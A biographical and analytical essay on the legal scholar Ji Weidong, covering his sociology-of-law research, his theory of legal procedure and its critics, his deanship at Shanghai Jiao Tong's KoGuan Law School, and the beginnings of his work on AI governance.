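# Ji Weidong: a legal scholar's career from Peking University and Kyoto to AI governance in Shanghai

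## Studies in Beijing and Kyoto, and the professorship at Kobe

Ji Weidong (季卫东, born in Nanchang in 1957) is a Chinese legal scholar who made his career in the sociology of law and now works largely on AI governance. He holds a senior professorship at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he heads the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies and the Center for AI Governance and Law. According to his faculty profile, *Ji Weidong*, he also chairs the computational-law association of the China Computer Federation and co-chairs the board of the UNU Global AI Network, a body of universities, firms, governments and civil groups under the United Nations University. Before moving to Shanghai, he spent most of 25 years in Japan, including 18 on the law faculty of Kobe University.

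Sociology of law, also called socio-legal studies, is the study of how law works in society, using observation and social theory as well as the reading of rules. Where a lawyer would usually ask what a contract statute requires, a sociologist of law asks whether merchants rely on the statute at all, and what else they rely on. Ji's route to AI starts from such questions. Once courts, public offices and companies leave some of their decisions to software, someone who studies how legal decisions work in practice has reason to study the software too. Ji's interest in this came late. *JI Weidong*, a profile from about 2013 on the online-course platform Coursera, lists his fields as sociology of law and comparative law, and his current university profile adds digital law.

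### Training, 1979–1993

Ji entered Peking University's law department in 1979, according to the law school's alumni magazine (2011), which interviewed him under the headline "An idealist on the road of law". Chinese legal education was then barely starting again. The Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 had shut down most of it, and universities had resumed competitive entrance examinations only in late 1977. There was also little law to teach. On 1 July 1979 the national legislature adopted seven statutes at once, including the first criminal code of the People's Republic. A general statute on civil law followed only in 1986, after Ji had left the country.

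Ji received his LL.B. in 1983 and then studied at Kyoto University, where he earned an LL.M. in 1987 and a doctorate in law in 1993. *法の近代と脱近代* ("Modernity and post-modernity of law"), a retiring Japanese sociologist's account of some 40 years in the field Ji entered at Kyoto, begins with a question inherited from the jurist Kawashima Takeyoshi about why law in Japan did not work as the ideal said it should. The first answers came from empirical studies of popular attitudes, courts and lawyers. The sociologist later turned to interpretive and critical theory, and came to treat law as embedded in a society's layers of meaning rather than as a fixed thing that society receives.

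Ji was publishing well before he received his doctorate in 1993. In 1987 *Social Sciences in China*, a Beijing journal, published his article on the uses and limits of systems theory in legal research. In 1990 the American *Law and Society Review* published his overview of the sociology of law in China, and a Japanese civil-law journal serialised his study of Chinese mediation. His article on the significance of legal procedure appeared in Beijing in 1993.

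### Kobe and Stanford

Kobe University appointed Ji associate professor in 1990, three years before Kyoto conferred the degree. He was a visiting scholar at Stanford Law School in 1991–92, became full professor at Kobe in 1996 and stayed until he moved to Shanghai in 2008. The older Coursera profile includes the 1990 appointment, but the current university profile lists only the full professorship, which makes his time at Kobe appear to be 12 years. *JI wei-dong*, his entry in Japan's research-grant database, KAKEN, partly supports the older profile, listing him as associate professor in 1994–95 and as professor by 1998.

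He also sat on the board of the International Sociological Association's committee on the sociology of law from 1994 to 2002, and on the council of the Japanese Association of Sociology of Law from 1999 until 2011, three years after he left Japan.

Ji's mid-1990s article *中国の市場秩序における関係と法律* ("Personal relations and law in China's market order") examined a problem that East Asian growth had raised for the thesis, associated with the German sociologist Max Weber, that a modern economy needs formal, predictable law. China's economy was growing fast without much of it. Ji proposed to begin with the facts, without uncritically adopting the Western ideal of the rule of law or defending Chinese business practice on ideological grounds.

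The central concept is *guanxi*, which he defines as a particular and lasting tie between individuals. Western market economies built credit on banks, insurance, limited liability and courts. In what Ji calls relational capitalism, relatives and people from the same district guarantee one another's dealings, with unlimited liability. He treats this as a working credit system that lawyers should analyse, and does not attribute it to culture alone. In a 1995 survey, Chinese sociologists found that rural migrants got more than 95% of their job information from relatives and friends. Following them, Ji sees this as a rational way to reduce the costs of moving and of dealing with strangers.

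Ji treats statutes as one force among several. A 1992 regulation had promised state-owned enterprises many management powers. Ji cites a survey of 14 of them, made after the regulation had been in force for half a year. Enterprises broadly held five, such as the power to decide what to produce and at what price. Four had almost no effect, including the power to hire and the power to refuse official levies, and the remaining five were very hard to put into practice. The survey measured the gap between written law and law in practice that the discipline studies.

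Ji also acknowledges the harms of the relational order. He reports that economic crime cases rose from about 20,000 a year in the early 1980s to 60,000 in the mid-1990s, while bribery's share of them grew from under a tenth to half. (Such counts also rise when prosecutors investigate more, and China had begun a large anti-corruption campaign in 1995.) He argues that personal ties can lower the cost of doing business but also weaken the enforcement of contracts, because a creditor who presses a claim puts the tie at risk. Reliable contracts therefore need general rules inside the networks. Drawing on the economist Douglass North, he expects such rules to come from bargaining among the state, organisations and individuals, and thinks the state is unlikely to undertake sweeping reform on its own initiative.

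Ji's earlier work on mediation had drawn an objection in Japan from Takamizawa Osamu, another scholar of Chinese law. Takamizawa warned against discussing China together with the Western movement for alternative dispute resolution, because China had not yet built an adequate system of litigation. In a long footnote, Ji replied that he had criticised the defects of Chinese dispute resolution and called for procedural reform, and that the movement's whole purpose was to look for alternatives to the Western trial. He argued that excluding China from that discussion would isolate the study of Chinese law. Takamizawa's point still has some force, because settling out of court means something different to people who could not have sued. Ji seems to accept this, since he also called for better procedure.

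### Four joint research projects

The market article used surveys conducted by other people. From 1994 Ji also belonged to teams that collected their own material, and KAKEN lists four such projects up to 2005. He was a co-investigator in all four, so their designs and results are the groups' work.

Kato Masanobu, a professor of law at Nagoya University, led the first, on Chinese legal consciousness (1994–95), meaning what people take law to be and what they expect from it. According to the KAKEN summary, the team predicted that law would play its strongest role in the United States, a weaker one in Europe and the weakest in East Asia, where people would rely more on other social norms. As a simple measure, the team proposed asking people what kind of law comes to mind when they hear the word "law". Thinking of criminal and administrative law would show the influence of the older East Asian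 tradition, in which law meant commands from above, while thinking of civil and commercial law would show the influence of Western codes. Differences between young and old, or between big cities and villages, would then indicate how far people had moved from the older view to the Western one.

KAKEN's *1994 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* says that the team had planned to start with a pilot survey. When the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences offered to collect 1,000 responses even for the pilot, the team made it the first round of the main survey. The team had also intended to reuse a questionnaire from Korea, but judged it statistically inadequate and wrote an almost entirely new one, which it tried out at Japanese universities. It expected to make international comparisons by combining groups of questions. The findings are in attached papers, not in the project summary.

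Fujimoto (2004), in *法意識の多重構造を探る* ("Exploring the multiple structure of legal consciousness"), set out the criticism that a questionnaire can only draw answers within the frame set by the researchers' hypothesis. The word-association measure is open to this criticism because someone who thinks of a criminal trial may have a recent news story in mind as easily as an inherited idea of law.

Kato also led the second project, on attitudes to contract in Asian countries (1998–2000), the last phase of a larger international comparison. The KAKEN summary mostly describes the data collection. The team collected 1,614 valid responses in Taiwan, 1,331 in India and 1,464 in Israel. It dropped Pakistan because of the military coup there (which the summary dates to 1998, though it happened in October 1999) and went to Egypt instead, where 691 business students responded. Cairo University's law school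 required the education ministry's approval for a similar survey, and the ministry had not replied by March 2001. Plans for Singapore also fell through. The combined data set covered 21 countries or areas, with small samples from two of them, Spain and Mexico. The summary does not report what people in these places think of contracts, and a sample of business students would be a weak basis for statements about Egyptians in general.

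The third project used historical comparison instead of questionnaires. Mitani Hiroshi, a professor at the University of Tokyo, led it from 2000 to 2002. Its English title refers to the "public sphere", while the Japanese title, given in KAKEN's *季 衛東*, uses *kōron* (公論), which means public opinion or public discussion. Scholars from Japan, Korea, China and the United States held seven workshops and an open symposium comparing Japan, Korea, China and Vietnam around 1900, to find out what possibilities democracy had in the region. KAKEN's *Formation of Public Sphere in East Asia* gives their main conclusion, that the habit of public discussion and the media that carried it had mattered more than the import of political ideologies or institutions. The group argued that societies with little liberal tradition could not take over liberal democracy as a complete set, and would do better to look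 for and combine practices from their own past that had allowed open discussion.

Mitani, in *日本「公議」機制的形成* ("The formation of the Japanese 'public discussion' system"), applied this to Japan. Describing the country's political history as "democratization" implies that it is incomplete by the standard of a finished Western model, although its parliament is central to government and its citizens have as much political freedom as those of the West. The group went further and recommended avoiding terms such as "democracy" and "human rights" altogether. But people who want to criticise a government need words for what it withholds, and Ji did not follow the advice strictly. In 2003 he published a Japanese article on Asian values and the protection of human rights. His paper for the project, printed the same year in a Hong Kong journal, dealt with the right of self-determination and constitutional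 theory.

The fourth project, on law and modernization in East Asia, received by far the largest grant, at 37.3 million yen, nearly twice the other three combined. Tanase Takao of Kyoto University led it from 2002 to 2005. The researchers studied how the global market was changing law in East Asia, especially in China, with Japan as the comparison. According to KAKEN's *Law and Modernization of the East Asia Society*, they interviewed corporate legal departments in China, Thailand and Japan about how they handled contracts. They also ran a nationwide survey in Japan on changing legal consciousness, then an adapted version in China. They published the Japanese results in Kyoto University's law review, but had not fully analysed the Chinese responses when the final report was due. The publications listed under Ji's name deal with constitutional review, judges' discretion, legal education and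 China's Supreme People's Court, which suggests that his part of the project concerned institutions more than attitudes.

### The Japanese books

Ji published three books in Japanese while at Kobe. *超近代の法* ("A Hypermodern Law") came out in Kyoto in 1999. Its title fits the market article, whose stated aims ended with the search for a rule of law beyond formal rationality. According to the Chinese text of the Coursera profile, the book won the first outstanding-book prize of the Japanese Association of Sociology of Law. The profile gives no year for the award, and its English text lists the book without the prize.

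A Tokyo publisher released Ji's second book, on legal change in modern China, in 2001. His third, *中国的裁判の構図* (2004, 285 pages), came out of Tanase's project. Its main title means roughly "The composition of Chinese-style adjudication", and the subtitle places China's judicial reform in the narrow space between public opinion and the management of personal records. Mitani's group had studied public opinion, and Ji brought that subject into the study of courts.

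## The theory of legal procedure

Ji's work on courts rests on a form of proceduralism, the view that a decision gains legitimacy from the fairness of the process behind it, even where people disagree about values. He set out this idea in 1993, while an associate professor at Kobe University, in "The Significance of Legal Procedure" (法律程序的意义), which appeared in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China*. A revised edition came out as a book in 2012, and an English translation opens Ji's *Building the Rule of Law in China*. In *Epilogue to the Enlarged Chinese Edition*, Ji explains that he put the article first because he sensed that procedural justice was the key to renewing China's institutions.

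Chinese jurists often complained in those years that their courts cared about the right result but little about how they reached it. Citizens had gained a general right to sue officials over their decisions only in October 1990. Ji came to the subject partly through Kyoto, where one of his mentors was Taniguchi Yasuhei, a specialist in procedure who later sat on the World Trade Organization's appellate body.

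In *社会变迁与法制* ("Social change and the legal system"), also from 1993, Ji argued that China had been reforming all century without building the institutions that a modern society needs. Its governments released power and then took it back, in what he called a "trap of dynamic equilibrium". To get out, he argued, China needed a "legal channel" connecting individuals' choices with the choice of institutions. He advised reformers to look in existing conditions for places where they could transplant, graft or grow something new. Procedural reform suits that advice because a government can change how it hears people without first changing its beliefs.

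### How procedure limits power

For Ji, procedure is an ordered way of reaching a legal decision, in which the decision-maker sorts out the points in dispute, hears each side fairly, and decides in terms the parties can understand or accept. Its opposite is arbitrary will. A trial is the clearest example of procedure, but legislation and arbitration also follow procedures.

Suppose a city wants to demolish a family's restaurant to widen a road, and the family sues. The city thinks the road is worth the loss, the family disagrees, and neither is likely to persuade the other.

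According to Qin Tiezheng's summary of Ji's article in *法學家的現實挑戰* ("The practical challenge for jurists", 2003), procedure screens out differences in rank that count elsewhere. The head of the city's construction office is far more powerful than a cook, but in court both are parties with the same right to speak and the same need for evidence. The outcome is also open at the start, because it can come only from free and equal argument. That gives the family a reason to go to court instead of blocking the bulldozers, and the office a reason to prepare its case.

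Ji's best-known image of procedure is the silkworm that shuts itself inside its own cocoon (作茧自缚). People who take part in a procedure bind themselves as they go. If a city office states in writing that a road must be twelve metres wide, it cannot easily ask for twenty once a family shows that a twelve-metre road would spare their kitchen. A judge who has rejected the city's land survey as faulty likewise cannot base her judgment on it. By the end, few outcomes remain possible, and the reasons for the one she chooses are on the record for a higher court to check.

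Suppose the family loses. They may still think the road is a waste of money, but they had a real chance of winning, they know which argument failed, and they can appeal on that point. They can therefore comply without agreeing that the city was right. In this way, a fair process can make a decision acceptable to people who still disagree with it. Some evidence supports this. The American psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents in the 1980s and found that their view of police and courts depended heavily on whether they felt fairly treated, and less on whether they had won, though they could mostly assume that nobody had fixed the result in advance.

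In Qin's political reading of the cocoon, procedure under an authoritarian power structure can turn a political deadlock into a legal question and avoid a direct clash with the people in charge. Ji describes a similar trend in his epilogue, where some political issues become legal, then procedural, and some procedural issues become technical. For example, whether a city may override its residents at all is a political question, but a judge can, without defying anyone, decide whether the city published the road plan thirty days before the hearing.

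Ji also expected procedure to change people's ideas of law. As Qin summarises it, parties who argue a case out for themselves may arrive at legal ideas that fit a changing society better than the statute does, and may rethink their existing ideas. Kato's surveys were meant to measure existing legal consciousness, whereas Ji was describing one way it might change.

### Constitutional review and the Japanese example

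Elections are procedures too, but Ji did not trust them on their own. In 1996 the political theorist Gan Yang argued for a unified Chinese state resting directly on individual citizens and their votes. Ji replied in *最重要的是自由權利的法制保障* ("What matters most is the legal protection of liberties") that isolated individuals are too weak to resist a concentrated state, that emotion can sway a direct vote in a large country, and that a majority could vote away private property. He wrote that an electoral system would sooner or later degenerate without judges to check it, and that it also needed local self-government.

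In 2002 he extended the argument to constitutional law, with articles on constitutional review and judicial independence. Constitutional review allows a court or another body to strike down laws that conflict with the constitution, and Ji's title linked it to strengthening judicial power. The subject was topical because in August 2001 the Supreme People's Court had allowed a woman to claim damages for a violation of her constitutional right to education, after another student had taken her name and her school place. But China's constitution gives the national legislature the power to supervise constitutional enforcement, and the court withdrew the 2001 ruling in 2008.

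Judicial review raises the question of why a constitution should bind people who never voted for it. Ji addressed this in 2003 in *憲政的規範結構* ("The normative structure of constitutionalism"). He quoted the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that ordinary law in a parliamentary state is only what the current majority decides. The makers of a constitution, by contrast, have a momentary privilege, because their will counts as the will of the whole people. Later citizens did not sign a social contract, and Ji concluded that for them the constitution's supreme force comes from the compulsion of history.

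Ji makes his fullest case for giving judges this power in *价值和制度的普遍性* ("The universality of values and institutions", 2011), an essay on Japan. Japanese judges had been independent since the nineteenth century, but before the war parliament was sovereign, so a new majority could change the law they applied. The American occupation added constitutional review to stop temporary majorities from undoing the new order. Ji writes that during the long rule of the Liberal Democratic Party, in alliance with civil servants and big business, factions inside the party imitated competition between parties, and independent courts kept the three allies from merging into a single power. He concludes that a state with fairly concentrated power can gain legitimacy by accepting limits that judges set.

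The example suits Chinese readers because he compares the party's eight factions to the eight minor parties that the Chinese Communist Party permits, and his lesson does not require anyone to give up one-party rule. He also warns that fast growth hides the defects of a power structure, that China's growth would slow, and that its leaders should make a rigid system more plural and flexible before then.

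The Japanese record supports his argument less well than he suggests, and part of the evidence against it is his own. He reports that the Supreme Court's administrators used evaluations and reappointments to push out left-wing judges. Lower courts gradually withdrew from constitutional review, and the Supreme Court has struck down little more than a dozen statutory provisions since 1947. Voters as well as judges limited the Liberal Democrats, who lost power after the elections of 1993 and 2009, whereas China's ruling party faces no such vote.

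### What Ji recommended for the courts

In *The Judicial Reform in China*, a paper from a 2012 conference in Indiana, Ji (2013) applied the theory to the ordinary courts. Chinese judges had wide discretion, and he saw reformers swinging between two ways of controlling it. One was to eliminate it mechanically, such as by using software to determine sentences. The other was to let outside powers or public opinion put pressure on judges, which only created a new form of discretion, exercised by others. Ji thought that discretion and public opinion could complement each other, but China had no stable framework for either. He wanted independent courts that follow fair procedure to provide one.

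He also proposed that China first establish the authority of its courts, which could then begin to check whether the government acts lawfully. Meanwhile, they would serve as neutral arbiters between interest groups and as enforcers of contracts, the role he had found missing when he wrote his market article in the 1990s. Ji considered this easier than shifting political power directly, and asked how comprehensive political reform could succeed if judicial reform could not.

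The plan required a ruler with enough practical rationality and a society that agrees on the rule of law. Both are large assumptions. Procedure is attractive because it works among people who disagree, but they must still agree to use it, and the most powerful party has the least reason to agree.

Ji (2022) gathered these arguments for English readers in *Towards the Rule of Law in China*, published by Cambridge University Press. In a chapter on the essence of the modern rule of law, he gives the political reason for reform. He argues that market reform and the opening to the world were making Chinese society plural, and that naked power cannot hold such a society together. It needs a new authority around which people can form a consensus. The rule of law protects liberty from power and gives a divided society one set of norms.

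Ji's chapter on judicial reform adds an economic reason. The Chinese state once managed the economy mainly by granting permits in advance, and has since moved towards court remedies after the fact. That works only if judges are strictly impartial and their rulings are final. But the chapter concludes that judicial independence is not established in how Chinese courts operate. Finality is also weak, because courts can reopen a judgment after the last ordinary appeal and losing parties can petition officials to intervene.

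By then the political climate had turned against him. In January 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhou Qiang, publicly told judges to resist "judicial independence" as a mistaken Western idea. According to The China Story's *Judicial (In)dependence Under Xi*, reforms have slightly raised the standing of courts against local governments, while the Party has tightened its control over judges. Drawing on research by the legal scholar Xin He, the article describes a shift from fragmented control based on judges' personal loyalty to their supervisors to direct, comprehensive control based on loyalty to the Party. In the restaurant case, the mayor might now find it harder to pressure the judge, though the Party would not.

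### Fair form and unjust substance

The main objection to Ji's theory is that a procedure can be fair in form while the decision it produces is unjust or politically controlled. In the restaurant case, the statute might set compensation at a tenth of what the business is worth, and the judge might apply it without any procedural error. Or a Party committee might tell the judge beforehand who will win, and the hearing might go ahead anyway. In both cases the good procedure would leave the family worse off, because it makes a bad decision look legitimate.

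Several Chinese scholars pressed Ji on the place of values. In 2002 Zheng Chunyan directly challenged the 1993 article's view of the value of procedure. The legal scholar Ji Tao called procedural reason's resistance to value nihilism "futile" in the title of a 2006 reply. Zhu Suli, one of China's best-known legal theorists, had already objected in 1997 that Ji Weidong leaned too far towards the West. In *在啟蒙傳統中的新憲政論* ("A new constitutionalism in the Enlightenment tradition"), a 2005 review of one of Ji Weidong's books, Jiang Yuhao complained that Chinese constitutionalism had always been about means and ends. Jiang wrote that since the 1980s people had stressed the usefulness of the rule of law so heavily that they dropped the question of its value.

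Sun Xiaoxia (2002) saw the conflict as part of procedure itself. People focus on the result of a trial or an election, but the rules behind it do not exist only to produce that result. Sun identified four such tensions: ends against means, the public against professionals, content against form, and the power of the decision-maker against the rights of the parties. These tensions can help as well as harm. For example, requiring consent restrains an arbitrary judge, while compulsion stops the parties from agreeing to just anything. On this view, a reformer has to balance form and substance case by case rather than choose one.

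Ji answered in a 2006 article on the formal and substantive sides of procedure, and his English collection presents a "new proceduralism" that would combine the two. He lists the contradiction between substantive and procedural justice as one of five in China's legal modernisation, along with that between formal and reflective rationality. The procedure he defends was never purely formal, either. In Qin's summary, it includes limits on official power and special protection for weaker parties, which are substantive commitments.

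The theory deals best with rigged trials. If someone has fixed the result beforehand, the outcome was never open, so the hearing fails Ji's test of what a procedure is. In practice, however, a family in the courtroom cannot see the instruction the judge received. Applying the test therefore depends on independent courts, which by Ji's account China does not have.

Ji relies on discussion to address the unjust statute. In a 2022 lecture, reported in KoGuan School of Law's *Perspective on the Three Elements of Law* (2022), he said that a plural legal system needs more communication, and that impartial procedures provide the setting and rules for it. He argued that discussion makes the law more reflective and democratic, so a legal system should balance the rationality of procedure with that of communication. The title of his 2025 book, *Procedure and Argumentation*, refers to both. In the restaurant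 example, owners who lose under a bad compensation rule can argue publicly against it until the legislature changes it. They can do so only where people are free to criticise the law, and courtroom procedure cannot guarantee this freedom.

Ji's theory of procedure rests on a judgment that people can agree on institutions more easily than on values. In the 2011 essay he urged China to look for universal institutions instead of universal values, a preference he later brought to the debate on AI. Getting everyone to share the same values, he wrote, means a revolution of the soul, with coercion, brainwashing and possibly religious war. But he conceded that asking what makes an institution universal leads back to values. His own procedure depends on at least one value, that the cook and the official deserve an equal hearing.

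## Dean and institute builder in Shanghai

Ji wrote his later essays on courts and institutions while also working as an academic administrator. He became dean of the law school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University in September 2008 and held the post until 2018. In Shanghai he also founded a journal and came to lead a scholarly association and a research institute, all devoted to the sociology of law.

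### The school before Ji

Shanghai Jiao Tong is best known for engineering, and law came late there. According to the KoGuan School of Law's history, the university's predecessor taught some constitutional and international law from 1901, but the present school began as a teaching and research unit in 1986. The unit took its first undergraduates in 1993 and became a department in 1996. The university did not open a law school until 8 June 2002, with 25 million yuan in initial funding.

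On 31 July 2007 the American foundation of Leo Koguan, a Chinese American businessman, gave the school US$30 million, roughly nine times the starting money. The school's history lists four purposes for the gift: a law building on the Xuhui campus, the hiring of famous professors, an academic brand, and the training of legal talent. It does not give the share for each purpose or the payment dates. The university renamed the school after Koguan on 20 September 2008, the month Ji became dean. Ji's professorship was a KoGuan chair.

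According to his Coursera profile, Ji resigned from Kobe and returned to China, where he also became a Changjiang Scholar, a title that the education ministry uses partly to attract academics from abroad. Shanghai could offer him the chair and the title, but neither that profile nor his faculty profile gives his reasons for accepting.

### Degrees, hiring and rankings

Ji arrived at a bad time for Chinese legal education. The number of law graduates had risen from 31,500 in 1999 to 208,000 in 2008, and law had one of the lowest employment rates of any subject. *Internationalizing Chinese Legal Education in the Early Twenty-First Century* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2017) argues that such domestic pressures pushed the leading law schools to look abroad. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, law firms in Beijing and Shanghai wanted graduates who could handle foreign investment, and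 schools competed to supply them.

New schools had a further motive because experts from the established schools judged them by domestic standards. Shanghai Jiao Tong struggled for almost a decade to win the right to award law doctorates, and foreign degrees and publications in English gave it another way to compete. The study is the fullest source on these years apart from the school's own publicity, but it is not fully independent because Li teaches at the school and Ji commented on drafts.

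The school launched its international programmes at the end of 2009. *KoGuan Law School*, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University brochure from about 2014, describes them as a catalyst for internationalising legal education. An English-taught master's degree in Chinese law followed in September 2010, with a year of courses and a year of thesis research. The school also opened its English courses to Chinese students. By 2015, according to Wang and colleagues, it had eleven joint master's programmes with law schools in North America and Europe, and student exchanges with more than 25 schools worldwide. In one joint programme, students spend the autumn in Shanghai and the spring at Emory University in Atlanta, which awards the degree.

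Other Chinese schools had started similar programs earlier. Tsinghua University in Beijing had offered an American master's degree with Temple University since 1999, and another Shanghai law school had been sending students to Wisconsin since the early 2000s.

Ji's clearest personal contribution was the "3+3" course, which he proposed in a 2009 article. The school's first special class in law, apparently the result of that plan, began in September 2010. Chinese law students normally spend four years on a bachelor's degree before starting a master's, but under 3+3 they start the master's after three years and spend three more on it. They can use the second of those years to take a master's degree abroad, usually in the United States. A student who starts university at 18 could therefore hold both a Chinese and an American master's degree at 24. Wang and colleagues present the double degree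 as the ideal case, and do not report how many students achieved it or how they paid for the year abroad.

Hiring also seems to have shifted under Ji toward professors with foreign degrees. In March 2015 Wang and colleagues gathered the biographies of law professors at nine leading schools, mostly from the schools' websites. Almost half of Shanghai Jiao Tong's professors had a foreign law degree, compared with about 23% across all nine schools, and half had published in a foreign-language journal. Of those the school had hired since 2010, more than 70% had foreign degrees. The study names three schools where the share had already reached 40% among recruits of 2000–2009, and Shanghai Jiao Tong is not one of them.

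But Tsinghua, under other deans, also passed 70% after 2010. Both were young law schools in universities strong in science and engineering, which probably mattered at least as much as the choice of dean. The study also found that fewer than 10% of Shanghai Jiao Tong's law professors had taken their highest degree there, compared with more than half at five of the older schools. This is even weaker evidence about Ji's policy, because a school that had only recently begun to award doctorates had few graduates of its own to hire.

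KoGuan School of Law also recruited from its Chinese rivals. In an announcement from 2012 or later, it named four new professors. Three came from Wuhan University, Fudan University and the East China University of Political Science and Law, and included a leading authority on Chinese labour law. The fourth had a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania and had worked at Yale. These appointments fit the gift's aim of hiring famous professors.

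The education ministry's evaluation centre ranked the school tenth in the country in January 2009, but Ji had been dean for only four months, too short a time for this first big success in the rankings to be his work. In the 2012 round the school ranked above Fudan's law school, long considered the best in Shanghai. QS, a British ranking company, placed it among the world's top 100 law schools from 2012 to 2014, as one of only three from mainland China in 2014. Wang and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for part of the rise: universities strong in science and engineering judge their staff more by the quantities that rankings count. The law school still ranked lower than the university as a whole.

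Rewarding international publication has drawbacks. At one elite law school in Shanghai, unnamed in the study, an article in any journal in the international Social Sciences Citation Index earned 240 points towards a professor's annual assessment. An article in most of the top Chinese law journals earned 135. Yet most of the indexed journals in which Chinese legal scholars published ranked fairly low. Many professors objected that law depends on local knowledge more than natural science does. The objection is especially strong for the sociology of law, because the people best able to check a study of a Chinese county court mostly read and write in Chinese.

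Kong Xiangjun, a former Supreme People's Court judge and intellectual property specialist, succeeded Ji. KoGuan School of Law's later announcement of Kong's successor, Peng Chengxin, gives this order of deans. It also records that the university made Peng both dean and deputy secretary of the school's Party committee, while someone else served as secretary. A dean in this system does not run a school alone, which is another reason to be careful about crediting Ji with everything that happened in those ten years.

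### Public roles

While dean, Ji was also vice-chair of the education ministry's guiding committee on legal education. The ministry set up the committee in 1997 to help standardise undergraduate law degrees around fourteen core courses. While Ji served on it, his own school was trying out a different structure.

He also sat on the World Economic Forum's council on justice, an expert group that the Forum convened to discuss policy. He was a member of Shanghai's arbitration commission and its administrative reconsideration committee. Administrative reconsideration allows citizens to ask the government itself to review an official decision, often before going to court. A family that objects to the demolition of its restaurant might start there, so this post was closely related to Ji's theory of procedure. His profiles list these roles but don't describe his work in them.

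### The Asian Journal of Law and Society

In a 2011 newspaper article that Wang and colleagues cite, Ji complained that internationalisation had so far been one-way, with Chinese schools importing foreign legal knowledge but doing little to present China's experience to the world. The *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, which he founded, was one response. KoGuan Law School and Cambridge University Press published the first issue in May 2014. Research Information's *Asian Journal of Law and Society* (2013) had announced that there would initially be two issues a year. In a blog post, Cambridge University Press (2014) said its reason for the launch was that good socio-legal work on Asia was increasing and its existing journals had no room for more.

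Ji's *Foreword* (2014) presents the journal as the first English-language law and society journal edited in Asia. He set three principles for contributors. They should explain society through law and law through society, start from collective ties (*guanxi*) rather than from the individual as conventional legal study does, and focus on how formal and informal rules interact. The last two principles restate the programme of his market article from the 1990s.

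The second principle is hard to defend as a description of the field, since much socio-legal research is about individuals, including the surveys of legal consciousness that Ji had worked on in Japan. Ji did promise to accept a wider range of work, and the first issue included it. The contents list of the Asian Journal of Law and Society (2014) has ten articles, including one on measuring the leanings of individual judges in the Philippines and one on the campaign to decriminalise homosexuality in Singapore. Only two dealt with China alone, and one of these was about lawyers' collective action over the trial of Li Zhuang, a defence lawyer whom a Chongqing court had jailed during a political campaign against organised crime.

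Ji also argued in the foreword that trade alone could not hold an Asian community together. A new Asian order, he wrote, needed "a fundamental consensus on social values". This is consistent with his 2011 preference for universal institutions over universal values only if people come to share values by talking to one another. Ji does put communication first in the foreword, followed by understanding, trust and consensus. But he does not explain there what should happen when talking fails to produce agreement, the problem his theory of procedure was meant to solve.

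Wang and colleagues rate the journal highly. Among ten foreign-language law journals with Chinese hosts, they single out Ji's as a peer-reviewed journal of original work that covers Asia as a whole. Some of the others mainly publish translations of their schools' Chinese articles or prefer work on Chinese legal problems. Liu, the study's second author, sat on the journal's editorial board and published an article in its first issue, so this is partly an insider's opinion. The first issue supports the claim of an international team, since the five editors-in-chief worked in China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

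The journal also served the school's interests. Chinese law professors needed to publish in English but struggled to get into foreign journals, so several elite schools started their own.

### The Shanghai association and the 2016 conference

The Shanghai Association of Law and Society was founded in July 2014 with Ji as its chair. It is a branch of the Shanghai Law Society, the city's official body for legal scholars and practitioners. Its largest recorded project was a national meeting on 29–30 July 2016, billed as the First Annual Conference of Socio-Legal Studies in China. The association hosted it with the editors of *Social Sciences in China*, the journal that published Ji's article on procedure in 1993.

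About 200 scholars and more than 60 graduate students attended, according to KoGuan School of Law's report. The organisers received over 200 papers and chose more than 80 authors to present theirs in twelve sessions. In one session, sociologists of law debated China's draft civil code with legal dogmatists, scholars who interpret and systematise legal rules. Another covered behavioural studies and cognitive neuroscience. Judges and practising lawyers from several cities joined the discussions. Ji's keynote was on decision procedure and legal communication in a "risk society", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society preoccupied with dangers of its own making.

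The organisers hoped to form a nationwide research network and to establish a law and society association within the China Law Society. On the first evening Ji chaired a discussion among some 70 scholars, who decided to publish the conference papers and to draft three policy proposals for the state, on the civil code, judicial reform and grassroots order. The school, which hosted the conference, described it in its report as epoch-making and without precedent. The attendance and the mix of universities show that Ji could bring the field together, but the report was written too early to show whether the proposals influenced any law.

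### The China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies

The founding date of the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies is less certain. According to an author note on the page for *Towards the Rule of Law in China* at Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, Ji has been a university professor and president of the institute since 2018. The Coursera profile from about 2013 lists many of his posts but not the institute presidency, and *China's First Annual Conference on Socio-Legal Studies Held in Shanghai* (2016), a short article in his own journal, identifies him only as chair professor and dean. The institute thus probably dates from the end of his deanship, although he could have taken over an existing body.

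KoGuan School of Law's *Research Centers* lists the institute among the school's 15 centres, and the two share staff. Cheng Jinhua, a Yale-trained professor at the law school, is the institute's vice-president. He also directs the Center for Empirical Legal Studies, which is under both the school and the institute, according to its Chinese-language page.

The centre uses statistics and large collections of court judgments to study courts, the legal profession and research methods, and explores how large language models could help legal research. Its members include scholars from other universities and a manager from a legal technology company. It publishes data sets on an open platform so that other researchers can repeat and compare studies. This work is the clearest research output connected with the institute, since the *Asian Journal of Law and Society* lists the law school and Cambridge,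 rather than the institute, as its publishers.

In its Chinese text, the centre also commits to building an "autonomous" system of legal knowledge with Chinese characteristics. The English text omits this phrase, which echoes Xi Jinping's 2022 call for China to develop its own system of knowledge in the social sciences. In his 2014 foreword, Ji had looked forward to a "universal ideal of good global governance". The two aims are compatible, because Chinese data can test general theories, but a centre officially required to develop a distinctively Chinese theory may find it harder to publish results that count against that theory.

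## AI governance: posts and arguments

In 2018, his last year as dean, Ji published an article in the Chinese journal *Oriental Law* on how AI was changing judicial power. Two years later, Shanghai Jiao Tong University made him director of a research centre on AI and law. He also holds three other AI posts, which allow him to advise and to bring people together, but not to make rules.

### The four posts

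Shanghai Jiao Tong University unveiled the Center for AI Governance and Law on 10 July 2020 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a yearly trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. The university's AI institute and the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies founded the centre, and it carries out work that they plan and commission. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2020), it studies AI governance, AI tools for legal work, legal uses of big data, network security and data management. Zheng Ge, a law professor and core member, divided this work into the "law of algorithms", which regulates software, and the "algorithm of law", which puts legal rules into software. Ji said the centre would propose a Chinese plan for AI governance. In its own report of the ceremony, the university called the centre the first institution in China to focus on the subject.

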